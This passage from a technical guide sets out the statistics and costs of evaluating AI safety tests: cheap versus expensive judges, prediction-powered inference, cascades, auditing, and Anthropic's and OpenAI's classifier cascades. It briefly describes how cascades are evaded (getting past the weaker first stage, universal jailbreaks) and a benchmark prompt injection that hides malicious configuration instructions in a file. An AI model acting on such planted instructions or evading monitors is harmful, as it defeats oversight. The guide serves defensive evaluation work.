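- T is the number of responses that the cheap evaluator scores.
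- p is the probability that a response also goes to the expensive rater.
- c_g is the price of a cheap score, and c_h the price of an expensive one.
- V is the variance of the expensive ratings. For yes-or-no ratings with a harmful rate h, it is h(1 − h).
- M is the average squared difference between the two ratings. When both are yes-or-no, it is the share of responses on which they disagree.

The variance of the estimate and the expected cost are then

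variance = (V − M + M/p) / T

cost = T × (c_g + p × c_h)

A lower p lets the budget cover more responses but makes the correction noisier. For a fixed budget, the best p minimises the product (c_g + p × c_h)(V − M + M/p). Only two terms of this product depend on p: p × c_h × (V − M), which rises with p, and c_g × M/p, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

p = √[(c_g/c_h) × M/(V − M)]

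If M is close to V or larger, the formula no longer gives a probability below 1. The expensive rater should then review every response, and there is no reason to pay for the cheap evaluator.

For example, suppose the harmful rate is 5%, the cheap evaluator is wrong on 2% of responses, and an expensive rating costs 100 times as much as a cheap one. V is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and M is 0.02, so

p = √[0.01 × 0.02/0.0275] = 0.085

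The expensive rater should see about 8.5% of the responses. The cost, as a share of the price of reaching the same precision with expensive ratings alone, is

(√(M/V) + √[(c_g/c_h)(1 − M/V)])²

which comes to 53%.

If an expensive rating costs $1 and a cheap one costs one cent, getting a standard error of half a percentage point with expensive ratings alone takes 1,900 of them, or $1,900. The combined method needs about 10,500 cheap ratings and 894 expensive ones, for $999. This uses about 1% of the common workload of a million responses, so a tester who wants one overall rate at this precision doesn't need to generate them all. Rates for separate languages or attack types each need their own sample.

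If the responses don't exist yet, c_g should include the cost of generating them. When Claude Fable 5.2 is the model under test, a response of the common workload's length costs 3.4 cents to generate, which raises c_g to 4.4 cents and the best p to 18%.

Making the cheap evaluator cheaper does little to lower the total cost. If it cost as little as Luna, the expensive rater would need to rate only 1.1% of the responses, but the total would still be 43% of the full price. Without tuning, even a free evaluator couldn't bring the total below M/V, or 42%. Saving more than that would require a more accurate evaluator.

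The benefit also shrinks as harm becomes rarer. At a harmful rate of 2%, V is 0.0196, so raw verdicts from an evaluator that is wrong on 2% of responses no longer help. At a harmful rate of 0.1%, yes-or-no verdicts with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% would save only about 4% of the expensive ratings, even after recalibration.

### The same calculation for a keyword rule

The keyword rule tested by Jeon and colleagues flagged 74.9% of responses, although only about 4.8% were harmful. V is therefore 0.046. The rule was wrong on 70% of all responses, which makes M about 15 times V, so the rule doesn't help at all in raw form.

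Recalibration would count each flagged response as 0.062 of a harmful response and each passed response as 0.007. These values are so close that they explain only 1.2% of the variance in the reference labels. Even if the rule were free, it would reduce the number of expensive ratings by only about 1%. Using it would raise the total cost if each of its labels cost more than about 1/300 of an expensive rating.

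The table gives the same calculation for other evaluators in that comparison. It shows how many fewer expensive ratings a tester would need for the same precision if the evaluator were free.

| Cheap evaluator | Saving, raw | Saving, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | 50% | 57% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 22% | 50% |
| Ettin, 150M | 0–12% | 28–31% |
| Ettin, 400M | None | 23% |
| Claude judge | None | 15% |
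| Keyword rule | None | 1% |

The small encoder has ranges because its published figures are slightly inconsistent. The judges' own votes may have helped decide the reference labels, which would exaggerate the judges' savings.

Despite its very high recall, the Claude judge would save only 15%, because it also flagged a fifth of the harmless responses. The small encoder would save about twice as much, although it missed far more of the harmful responses. The encoders would probably save more if the tester used their scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, which treat a score just above the threshold the same as a score near 1.

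### Calling it more often where the cheap evaluator is uncertain

A fixed p sends the expensive rater many responses that the cheap evaluator almost certainly got right, such as short refusals. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore derive a second rule, in which the probability depends on the response. Let u(x) be the expected squared difference between the two ratings for a response x. The rule is

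p(x) = γ × √u(x), or 1 if that is larger

where γ is a constant set by the costs and error rates. If no probability reaches 1, γ is √[(c_g/c_h)/(V − M)]. Otherwise, the tester finds it by trying a range of cut-offs above which every response goes to the expensive rater.

As in stratified sampling, the tester then has to reweight the results. If a response had a one-in-ten chance of selection, its difference H − G counts ten times.

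In the worked example, suppose the cheap evaluator's errors are concentrated in a difficult tenth of the responses. It is wrong on 15.5% of these and 0.5% of the rest, which is still 2% overall. The expensive rater should then rate 24% of the difficult responses and 4.3% of the others.

| Plan | Cheap verdicts | Expensive ratings | Cost | Share of full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive rater only | 0 | 1,900 | $1,900 | 100% |
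| Fixed probability | 10,500 | 894 | $999 | 53% |
| Probability based on uncertainty | 7,900 | 493 | $572 | 30% |

These savings require a good estimate of u(x). If the cheap evaluator gives a calibrated probability g that a response is harmful, then u(x) is g(1 − g), which is largest at 0.5. But an evaluator can be confidently wrong. Suppose it passes a harmful response that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection. If that response is selected, its correction counts a thousand times, which would move the estimate by ten percentage points in a test of 10,000 responses. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), which proposed this kind of sampling, recommends mixing the uncertainty-based probabilities with a uniform one so that no response has a very small chance of selection.

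Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, question whether the uncertainty-based part helps. They reran one of Zrnic and Candès's experiments, on a post-election survey, and found that purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than an equal mix of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling. The results were similar on two other real datasets and one synthetic one. This is a good reason to start with a fixed probability, though it doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes the tester knows u(x).

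### Tests on real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both rules on Chatbot Arena, where they estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's. The expensive rating was the majority preference from ten calls to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The cheap rating was a probability from a fine-tuned Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. They set the sampling probabilities using error estimates from comparisons between other models. The uncertainty-based rule reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget required when using only the expensive rater.

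They also built a version with only the quarter of comparisons on which Gemma was most certain and the quarter on which it was least certain. As the theory predicts, the uncertainty-based rule had its largest advantage over a fixed probability on this version, where it needed about half of the full budget to reach the same accuracy.

A tester with no earlier data has to spend part of the budget estimating the cheap rater's errors before deciding how often to call the expensive rater. Angelopoulos and colleagues sent the first 200 examples to the expensive rater and used the results to set the probabilities of calling it for the rest. Those 200 ratings also count towards the final estimate. The gains were consistent but smaller than with borrowed error estimates. On a question-answering dataset with human labels as the expensive rating, the uncertainty-based rule did only slightly better than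 the fixed one. A version given the cheap rater's true errors often did much better than both, so the weak point was the uncertainty estimate.

Two hundred examples are very few for a safety test. At a 5% harmful rate, they would contain about ten harmful responses. If an evaluator got four of the 200 wrong, or 2%, its true error rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%. Under the formula, an error rate of 0.8% would mean sending 4% of responses to the expensive rater, while a rate of 5% would mean not using the cheap evaluator at all.

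p doesn't have to be exact. In the worked example, halving or doubling it raises the cost only from 53% to 55% of the full price. A wrong p makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A tester without good error estimates could send 5–15% of responses to the expensive rater and lose little, if the cheap evaluator is reasonably accurate and the cost ratio is near 1 to 100.

All of these experiments measured answer quality. Preferences between two strong models are often fairly evenly split, which makes V much larger than it is at a harmful rate of 5%. The formulas apply to safety tests, but the percentages saved may differ.

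### Which labels the estimate refers to

Prediction-powered inference estimates the rate that would result if the expensive rater labeled every item. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, this was how often Gemini would choose GPT-4's answers, which may differ from how often people would.

A tester might use Luna as the cheap evaluator and Fable, which costs 80 times as much, as the expensive one. Suppose people would call 5% of the responses in the common workload harmful, and Fable had a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% against human labels. The estimate would then settle at 6.7%. Calling Fable more often would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

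An expensive judge's bias can also vary by subject. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combines three automatic evaluators into a panel and checks it against human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The panel agreed with the labels 89% of the time, but it missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If a tester used this panel as the expensive rater, biology would look safer relative to cybersecurity than it is, unless false alarms offset the difference. The human labels also have limits, because the labelers were experienced red-teamers but not subject experts.

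To estimate the human rate, the tester can add a third stage:

estimated rate = average cheap score over all responses + average of (judge − cheap score) over a random sample + average of (human − judge) over a smaller random sample

With the error rates assumed for Fable, 500 human labels would give a standard error of about 0.65 points if the first two averages added little error, compared with 0.97 points from the same labels alone.

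*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) works out how to divide a budget among raters that differ in price and accuracy, and which of them to combine on the same response. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes that choice separately for each item. When estimating a rate from income data, it produced intervals 7.5% narrower than the best version with a single cheap predictor, a gain that would otherwise take about 17% more data. In another test, the method used the cheap predictor almost exclusively at every budget, so adding a mid-priced judge doesn't always help.

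## Finding rare failures with a cascade

Labelling 1,000 responses is enough to give a fair estimate of a 5% harmful rate, but the sample has only a 1% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses. Finding failures that rare requires scoring far more responses, so the price of each verdict matters more. A cascade keeps the price down by running a cheap evaluator on every response and passing only some of them to an expensive one.

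### The odds of seeing a rare failure

If a failure occurs at rate h and a tester scores n random responses with an evaluator of recall r, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r × h)^n

If a perfect evaluator finds no failures in n samples, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, by the same rule used earlier for false positives. If the evaluator catches only a share r of failures, that limit rises to about 3/(r × n).

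A perfect judge that scores a random 1% of the common workload checks 10,000 responses. If it finds no failures, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures in the million responses. The table compares this judge's chance of finding at least one failure with that of a much weaker evaluator that scores every response but catches only half of the failures.

| Failures in the million responses | Perfect judge on 1% | 50% recall on everything |
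|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 97% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A perfect judge run on a random 1% of the responses catches, on average, only as many failures as a judge with 1% recall run on all of them.

The weak evaluator has this advantage only if its misses are independent. If it can't detect one kind of failure, as ShieldGemma could hardly detect fraud, it will miss every example, and the 1% sample is more likely to find one. What it flags also needs checking. With a false positive rate of 2%, it would mix ten real failures with 20,000 false alarms, which are too many for people to read but manageable for a stronger judge.

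### What a cascade costs and catches

The cost per response is

cost = first-stage price + s × second-stage price

where s is the share of responses that the first stage passes on. Cunningham and colleagues use the same formula in their study of cheap monitors, but count only harmless inputs in s, because harmful ones are a negligible share of real traffic. In the common workload they are 5%, so s is first-stage recall × 0.05 + first-stage false positive rate × 0.95.

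The first stage saves money only if its price is less than (1 − s) times the price of the second.

In the simplest cascade, a response counts as harmful only if both stages flag it, so

cascade recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on the harmful responses passed on

A cascade's recall can never exceed that of its first stage. Testers often estimate it by multiplying the two stages' separately measured recalls, which is valid only if their misses are independent. This assumption hardly matters when the recalls are 85% and 95%, because the product is 81% and the true figure must lie between 80% and 85%. It matters much more when both recalls are 60%, because the product is 36% but the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Responses that are hard for one evaluator are often hard for the other, so the product is more likely to be too low than too high. Testers can avoid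 the assumption by running both stages on the same set of labelled harmful responses.

### Designs for the common workload

The table shows the cost of several designs that use Claude Fable 5.2 as the expensive judge, at standard prices. The shares flagged and missed come from Jeon and colleagues' comparison, where about 4.8% of responses were harmful. The Luna rows use GPT-6 Luna's price and assume error rates equal to those of two judges that ran on older small models in that comparison: the SORRY-Bench judge on GPT-4o mini and the Claude judge on Claude Haiku 4.5.

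| Design | Responses that reach Fable | Cost | Harmful responses the cheap evaluator misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable on everything | 1,000,000 | $14,000 | None |
| Keyword rule, then Fable | 749,000 | $10,500 | 1,850 |
| Luna at the Claude judge's error rates, then Fable | 251,000 | $3,690 | 300 |
| Ettin 400M encoder, then Fable | 134,000 | $1,940 | 7,300 |
| Luna at the SORRY-Bench judge's error rates, then Fable | 73,000 | $1,200 | 5,600 |
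| Luna alone, at the SORRY-Bench judge's error rates | None | $175 | 5,600 |

The encoder reduces the cost from $14,000 to about $1,900, but the cascade then misses at least 14.6% of the harmful responses, however accurate Fable is. In the pricing section's example, training and maintaining an encoder added about $10,000 in fixed costs, which would use up most of the saving on a single test of this size.

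The keyword rule removes a quarter of the Fable calls but also discards 3.7% of the harmful responses. A tester who filtered this way could never find a phishing email that follows an apology, however many responses the model produced.

Luna with the Claude judge's error rates looks like the best of the cascades. The judge flags a quarter of all responses, which makes it a poor evaluator on its own. By the last section's calculation, it would reduce the number of expensive ratings needed to estimate a rate by only 15%. It does very well as a first stage, because it misses few harmful responses and Fable can clear its false alarms. This design saves about $34 for each harmful response it misses, compared with less than $2 for the keyword rule or the encoder. The 99.4% recall used in this calculation may be too high, since the judge's own votes may have helped decide the reference labels.

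If Luna is good enough to use for the final classification, there is little reason to run a filter before it. Filtering with the encoder first would save about $90 per million responses but miss up to 7,300 harmful ones.

When failures are very rare, the cascade usually needs a third stage, in which people confirm them. If the million responses contain ten failures, Luna flags about 32,000 harmless responses at the SORRY-Bench judge's error rates. Fable cuts these to 640, assuming the same 95% recall and 2% false positive rate as before and errors independent of Luna's. People can review those for about $640, at $1 each. The whole search costs about $1,270 and should find eight of the ten failures. For the same money, a tester could run Fable on 37,000 random responses and have people check its flags, but would have only a 30% chance of finding at least one failure.

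The figure of 640 holds only if the two judges make different mistakes. If Luna had also wrongly flagged every response that Fable wrongly flagged, 20,000 false alarms would remain, and reading them would cost more than running Fable on everything.

### Setting the first threshold

A first stage that gives scores can trade cost against recall. The tester chooses the recall that the first stage must reach, then finds the highest threshold that meets it:

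1. Collect harmful responses that played no part in training the evaluator, and score them.
2. Start with a threshold low enough to flag all of them.
3. Raise the threshold step by step, counting the harmful responses that fall below it.
4. Stop before the number of misses becomes too high to support the target.

To be 95% confident that a threshold's true recall is at least 95%, a tester with 200 harmful responses can allow only four misses. Ten misses would give a measured recall of exactly 95%, but the true recall could well be 91%. If the threshold misses none, 59 harmful responses are enough.

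After the encoder has scored the whole workload for $60, the tester can count the responses above any threshold to calculate what Fable would cost before running it, without needing labels. If the recall target requires sending 40% of responses to Fable, Fable will cost $5,600. A tester with a fixed budget can instead send as many of the highest-scoring responses as the budget allows and then measure recall, which may be lower than they want.

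Published thresholds are often unsuitable for a first stage. Jeon and colleagues searched only for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, to avoid flagging everything or nothing, and their 150-million-parameter encoder had a recall of 58%. A filter that passes its flags to a better judge may need a threshold below 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the two stages of a cascade at Anthropic by different criteria. They kept their usual limit of flagging 0.1% of ordinary conversations for the second stage, but set the first threshold so that the classifier flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming.

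In their earlier study of monitors, Cunningham and colleagues varied the share of inputs that the first stage passed to the strongest classifier. With a large share, the cascade was sometimes slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the first stage filtered out many inputs that classifier would have wrongly flagged and few it would have correctly flagged. The cascade could do worse than the first stage alone if the share was too small, because every input not passed on was counted as harmless.

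They also suggest having the first stage sort inputs into definitely harmless, definitely harmful and unsure, and pass on only the unsure ones. This can avoid many calls to a stronger judge in a jailbreak test where nearly half of the attacks succeed. It avoids very few when failures are rare, because almost everything the first stage flags is harmless, and a tester would still want a stronger judge to confirm the few responses it was sure were harmful.

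### Escalation with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a cascade that escalates uncertain items, with a statistical guarantee. A cheap judge gives a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence reaches that judge's threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, a stronger judge evaluates the item. If even the strongest judge isn't confident enough, the item gets no verdict.

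The thresholds come from a few hundred human labels. For a given threshold, the method counts how often the judge's confident verdicts disagree with the human labels and uses the exact binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It starts with a very strict threshold and loosens it until the upper limit exceeds the disagreement rate the user will accept. The same calculation gives the four allowed misses in the example above.

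The guarantee also depends on a usable measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 was overconfident, whether they used the probability it assigned to its verdict or prompted it for a confidence estimate. They got a better measure by prompting the judge five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaging the results. On one dataset, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 percentage points to about 10.

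The researchers tested the cascade on Chatbot Arena, where a judge predicts which of two answers people preferred. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. They set a target of 85% agreement, accepted a 10% chance of missing it, and used 500 labels to choose the thresholds. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the cascade met the target in 91% of runs. Choosing GPT-4's threshold by measured agreement, without the upper limit, met the target in only 54% of runs.

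GPT-4 gave 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts, but it also ran on the 37% of items that got no verdict, so it must have run on nearly half of all items. Its share of the verdicts therefore understates the method's cost. With five prompts per judge, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item. A version with one prompt per judge kept the guarantee, cost 34% less than GPT-4, and gave verdicts on 61% of the items.

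The cascade gives no verdict on some items, which would cause trouble in a safety test. Jung and colleagues found that people also disagreed more about these items, so the skipped responses would probably include many of the borderline ones, and people would have to label them.

The method also guarantees only overall agreement, which can be high when harm is rare even if the evaluator finds no harmful responses. A tester should therefore apply the same upper limit to harmful responses alone, which guarantees recall. The guarantee assumes that the labelled sample resembles the responses being tested. It held when Jung and colleagues chose thresholds on some models' answers and tested them on other models' answers, but they didn't test it against anyone trying to fool the judges.

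### Auditing what the first stage clears

The expensive judge never evaluates a response that the first stage has cleared. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers therefore only need to get a response past the weaker model. In an offline test, the first stage can also miss a whole category of failures, and the results will not show that anything was missed.

The remedy is to send a random sample of the unflagged responses to the expensive judge as well. With the 400-million-parameter encoder as the first stage, 866,000 responses go unflagged, of which about 7,300 are harmful. Running Fable on 5,000 of the unflagged responses costs $70 and should find about 42 harmful ones. A sample of this size is likely to reveal a kind of failure that the encoder misses often, but not one that it misses only a few times. If 500 examples of one kind have gone unflagged, the sample has a 94% chance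 of including at least one, compared with 6% if only ten have.

A tester can often act on a single missed response. They can read it, work out why the first stage didn't flag it, and search the saved responses for similar ones. To find these, they might lower the threshold for one attack type or run a cheap judge with instructions written for that kind of failure.

The audit should include the lowest-scoring responses too, because an evaluator can be confidently wrong. Li demonstrated this with simulated declines in answer quality that were confined to one topic and that the cheap judge could not detect. One rule called the strong judge on items near the cheap judge's decision boundary. It detected the decline only by calling the strong judge so often that it cost 87–89% as much as using that judge on everything. Another published rule, which also relied on the cheap judge's scores, called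 for no extra checks. Li's own rule sends items to the strong judge at random, starting at a low rate and raising it as that judge's scores provide more evidence of a decline. It cost 21–28% of the full price, but did no better than a fixed rate on the faintest declines.

Li's experiments also support auditing each category separately. When the strong judge evaluated 10%, 20% or 30% of items, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild decline in one topic, while a monitor that pooled all topics never did.

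An audit by Fable can't find failures that Fable misses. If the encoder and Fable both miss the same 2,000 of the 50,000 harmful responses, the audit will omit those 2,000 and estimate the encoder's recall at 89% when it is really 85%. Shared misses are plausible here because Jeon and colleagues trained their encoders on the votes of LLM judges, so any failure that most of those judges missed was labelled harmless in the training data. People should therefore label at least part of the audit sample.

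Building the stages differently makes shared errors less likely. The scores of the probe and text classifier that Cunningham and colleagues combined were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers that monitor it, to make the two less correlated.

### Cascades in live services

Anthropic and OpenAI both run cascades on live traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that this design suits a service because, when the first stage flags a harmless conversation, the result is a second check instead of a refusal. The company can therefore set the first stage to flag many more conversations.

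The figures from *Constitutional Classifiers++* show how Anthropic's system developed. Compute is measured relative to the oldest design, and a "serious weakness" means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Compute | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
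| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a combined probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the first cascade, one classifier read everything and passed about 10% to a second classifier about three times its size. This used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but a factor of three came from using a newer, more efficient model in the second stage. Using two stages contributed only about a factor of two, because the first stage was still fairly large and used 77% of the compute.

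Replacing the first-stage classifier with a probe removed almost all of that compute. In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which weighted the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received. The system used about an eighth as much compute as the first cascade.

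The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on robustness. The last three weakness rates come from two, five and one successful attacks, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Still, they suggest that adding a cheap first stage didn't make the system much easier to break. Expert red-teamers outside the main bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many forbidden requests) for the first cascade, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

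The savings were also smaller on live traffic than in offline tests. On recorded red-team conversations, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe could cut the classifier's compute a hundredfold while making the system more robust than the classifier alone. Passing 5.5% of live traffic to the classifier cuts its compute only about eighteenfold. A tester should measure that share on a sample of the real workload before budgeting for the second stage.

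For GPT-5.6, OpenAI first uses fast classifiers for the easier task of deciding whether a conversation is about biology or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard reads it, applies a detailed list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. To get past the first stage, an attacker has to disguise the conversation's subject, which is probably harder than making a harmful request look innocent. But every harmless biology question also reaches the expensive reasoning model. OpenAI has used the same arrangement for self-harm, with small classifiers chosen for high recall.

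The whole cascade had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI measured this on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, so recall on ordinary harmful requests may be higher. Recall was lower on prompts alone (87.7% and 74.9%) and on generated text alone (89.7% and 79.8%), presumably because the full monitor can flag a conversation based on either one. An offline tester can use the same approach with a first stage that scores the prompt and response separately and passes the pair to the next stage if either score is high.

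Recall on a fixed set of examples is weak evidence of how well a cascade will catch a determined attacker. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. However, it could see the reasoning model's thoughts and the classifiers' labels, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has since worked on handling context that spans several conversations, which neither stage of a cascade can judge if it reads each conversation separately.

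## Choosing evaluators for a given test and budget

The right evaluator depends on five things, which a tester should settle in this order:

1. The decision that the result will inform. Estimating or comparing rates requires known, stable error rates, while finding failures requires high recall.
2. The cost of a miss and of a false alarm. If checking a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $100, the tester should flag any response with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful.
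3. The time limit. A filter that must act within milliseconds needs a probe or an encoder, while a test that can wait overnight qualifies for discounts.
4. The length of the texts. A judge costs more with every token, and small encoders can typically read only several thousand tokens at once.
5. The volume, including later tests. A classifier has to score enough responses to repay the cost of training it.

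A rule should handle any failure that can be checked exactly, such as a leaked string or an altered file. For other failures, a cheap LLM judge is a sensible starting point, because it needs no training and costs less than $200 per million responses. A tight time limit or a very large volume is a reason to switch to a classifier. If the cheap judge makes too many mistakes, a stronger one can review part of its work. Every plan also needs some human labels to measure error rates.

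| Test | Time limit | Main danger | Suggested evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly regression test | By morning | The evaluator changes | Exact-fact rules and one fixed cheap judge |
| Release decision | Days or weeks | A miss, or an uncorrected bias | Cheap judge, strong judge on its flags, human labels |
| Automated search | Seconds per step | False alarms | Cheap judge in the loop, a different judge to confirm |
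| Live traffic | Milliseconds to block | False alarms that block users | Probe or encoder, then a judge |
| Agent transcripts | Usually hours | Harm that the final answer hides | State checks, then a judge |

### A nightly regression test

A regression test checks whether the latest version of a model behaves worse than an earlier one. If the test produces 20,000 responses a night, GPT-6 Luna would score them for $3.50 a night, or about $1,280 a year. Batch processing halves the price but can take 24 hours, which may be too slow. OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists a 40% discount for Luna on eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours.

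If Luna has the SORRY-Bench judge's error rates (88.8% recall and a 3.2% false positive rate), a change of about 0.6 percentage points in the harmful rate would be statistically significant at the 5% level. But a test repeated every night at that level would raise about 18 false alerts a year if the model never changed. Requiring a difference of three standard errors cuts this to about one a year but raises the smallest detectable change to about 0.9 points. The tester should compare each night with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous night, because a slow decline might never produce a large overnight change.

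The evaluator must stay the same throughout, so the tester should also re-score the labelled anchors every night.

### A release decision

Suppose a developer will release a model only if the upper 95% confidence limit on its harmful rate is below 6%, and the test estimates the rate at 5%. Whether the model passes then depends on the precision of the estimate. With 1,000 human labels alone, the standard error is 0.69 points and the upper limit is about 6.1%, so the model fails. Combining the same labels with a cheap judge's verdicts, as in the tuned method described earlier, lowers the standard error to 0.54 points and the upper limit to 5.9%, so the model passes. With only the uncorrected verdicts of the GPT-4 judge in that example, the estimate would have been 8.9% and the model would have failed.

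The tester should fix the limit, the confidence level and the evaluator before seeing any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep trying judges until one produces the result people want.

If a single severe failure would stop the release, an average isn't enough to decide whether to release. The test needs a cascade that scores every response, and people to confirm any failures it finds.

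### An automated search for failures

An automated search tries a prompt, scores the model's response, uses the score to choose the next prompt, and keeps whatever scores highest. Harmful responses score high, but so do harmless ones that the evaluator misclassifies as harmful. If the model rarely produces harmful responses, the misclassified ones are easier to find, so the search mostly collects those.

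Suppose one response in a thousand is harmful, and the evaluator has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. A search that makes up to 100 random attempts per request and stops at the first flag would report success on 88% of requests, but only 4% of those successes would be real. That share falls further as the model gets safer, because there are fewer harmful responses to find and just as many false positives.

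A search guided by an evaluator's scores can do worse than random attempts, because it moves towards the kinds of text that the evaluator misjudges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes two ways this happens. The GCG-REINFORCE attack uses the judge's score directly in its optimisation. Best-of-N only generates many candidates and picks the one the judge rates most harmful, but that is enough to accumulate false positives.

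It helps to have a different judge confirm each flag before the search stops. If Claude Fable 5.2 has 95% recall, a 2% false positive rate and errors independent of the first judge's, the reported success rate falls from 88% to 12%, and 68% of the reported successes are real. For 1,000 requests, judging would cost about $17 with Luna and $27 with Fable. The search should not use Fable's verdicts to choose its next prompt, or it will exploit Fable's mistakes too. People should then read the 118 or so remaining reported successes.

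### Live traffic

An operator may want to block harmful replies before users see them, or only to find out how often they occur. Blocking needs a very low false positive rate. On ten million replies a day, a rate of 0.1% would wrongly block about 10,000, and a rate of 2% about 200,000. A probe or encoder can quickly screen every reply and send the suspicious ones to a slower evaluator, as Anthropic's system does.

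An operator who monitors replies afterwards can use a judge at the batch price. Scoring a random sample of 10,000 replies a day with Luna costs less than a dollar, and a sample that size is enough to follow a common problem. But if only one reply in 10,000 is harmful, the sample contains about one harmful reply a day. To find the other 999, the operator would have to score all ten million of the day's replies, which costs $875.

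### What an agent transcript costs to judge

Agent transcripts are much longer than chatbot transcripts because they include every tool call and its result. This table shows the cost of judging a 100,000-token transcript with 500 tokens of instructions and a 50-token verdict, at standard rates.

| Judge | One transcript | With 1,000 reasoning tokens | 10,000 transcripts, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
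| GPT-6 Luna | 1.0 cent | 1.1 cents | $101 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 20 cents | 21 cents | $2,015 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | 81 cents | 85 cents | $8,060 |

Reasoning nearly quadruples the cost of judging a short response, but it adds only about 5% here because almost all of the cost comes from the transcript. A tester can therefore afford to let the judge reason if doing so improves its accuracy on a labelled sample.

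Some providers charge more for very long prompts. OpenAI's enterprise input price doubles above 272,000 tokens. Anthropic generally charges the same rate per token for 900,000 tokens as for 9,000, but Claude Haiku 5.5's $0.10 price covers only prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. A 100,000-token transcript plus instructions would slightly exceed that limit.

A tester who asks several questions about one long transcript should put the transcript before the instructions so that the provider can cache it. Asking GPT-6.2 Astra four questions separately would cost $3.22 without caching and about $1.14 with it. Asking all four in one call would cost about $0.81.

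### Checking the final state

A state check applies an exact-fact rule to what an agent has changed, such as files, account settings or the log of a simulated payment service. Its cost doesn't depend on the transcript's length.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, August 2026) provides the best evidence on how state checks compare with a judge. It tested agents on 128 cases, each combining an ordinary task with a malicious instruction hidden in a document, message or other material. In one case, the agent has to configure a search index and summarise three policy topics. The supplied configuration file also contains instructions to store a password-like token in plain text and share the index with the whole workspace. A program can check whether either setting appears in the final configuration.

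A GPT-5.4 judge also read each transcript, the tool calls and the recorded changes, and gave four verdicts. The researchers compared samples of these verdicts with state checks or human labels.

| Verdict | Reference | Transcripts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent completed the task | State check | 360 | 92.5% | 0.83 |
| The attack succeeded | State check | 360 | 89.7% | 0.77 |
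| The attack left a lasting change | Human labels | 300 | 84.3% | 0.65 |
| The agent identified the risk | Human labels | 300 | 85.7% | 0.69 |

The judge and the state check gave different results for the attack in 37 of 360 transcripts. The paper doesn't report which was right, and a state check can miss an attack that achieves its goal in an unexpected way. Still, if the check covers the harm the tester cares about, replacing it with a judge adds cost and probably errors. Errors on this scale would barely affect a comparison between the extremes in the main results, where attack success ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%, but they could reverse the order of two models that scored 54.0% and 54.7%.

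A test also needs to check that the agent did its job, because an agent that crashes leaves every file unharmed. Bai and colleagues exclude runs that failed because of rate limits or other provider errors, so that an outage doesn't count as safe behaviour. They acknowledge that these exclusions may not be random.

State checks can't show whether an agent behaved carefully. In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent asked to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" with an office account. The user hasn't named the people, and several accounts exist. An agent that guesses correctly makes the same booking as one that asks first. On average, the 13 agents they tested handled only 7% of such ambiguous requests safely.

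The benchmark therefore uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to judge whole transcripts. Two people audited 216 of them and agreed on 210. The judge matched 202 of those 210, or 96%. Leaving out the six disputed transcripts slightly raises the judge's score, but the result is still good evidence that a judge can apply specific criteria to an agent's behaviour. Using a judge also means the tester doesn't have to build a working environment for every case, since the benchmark's tools only return simulated results.

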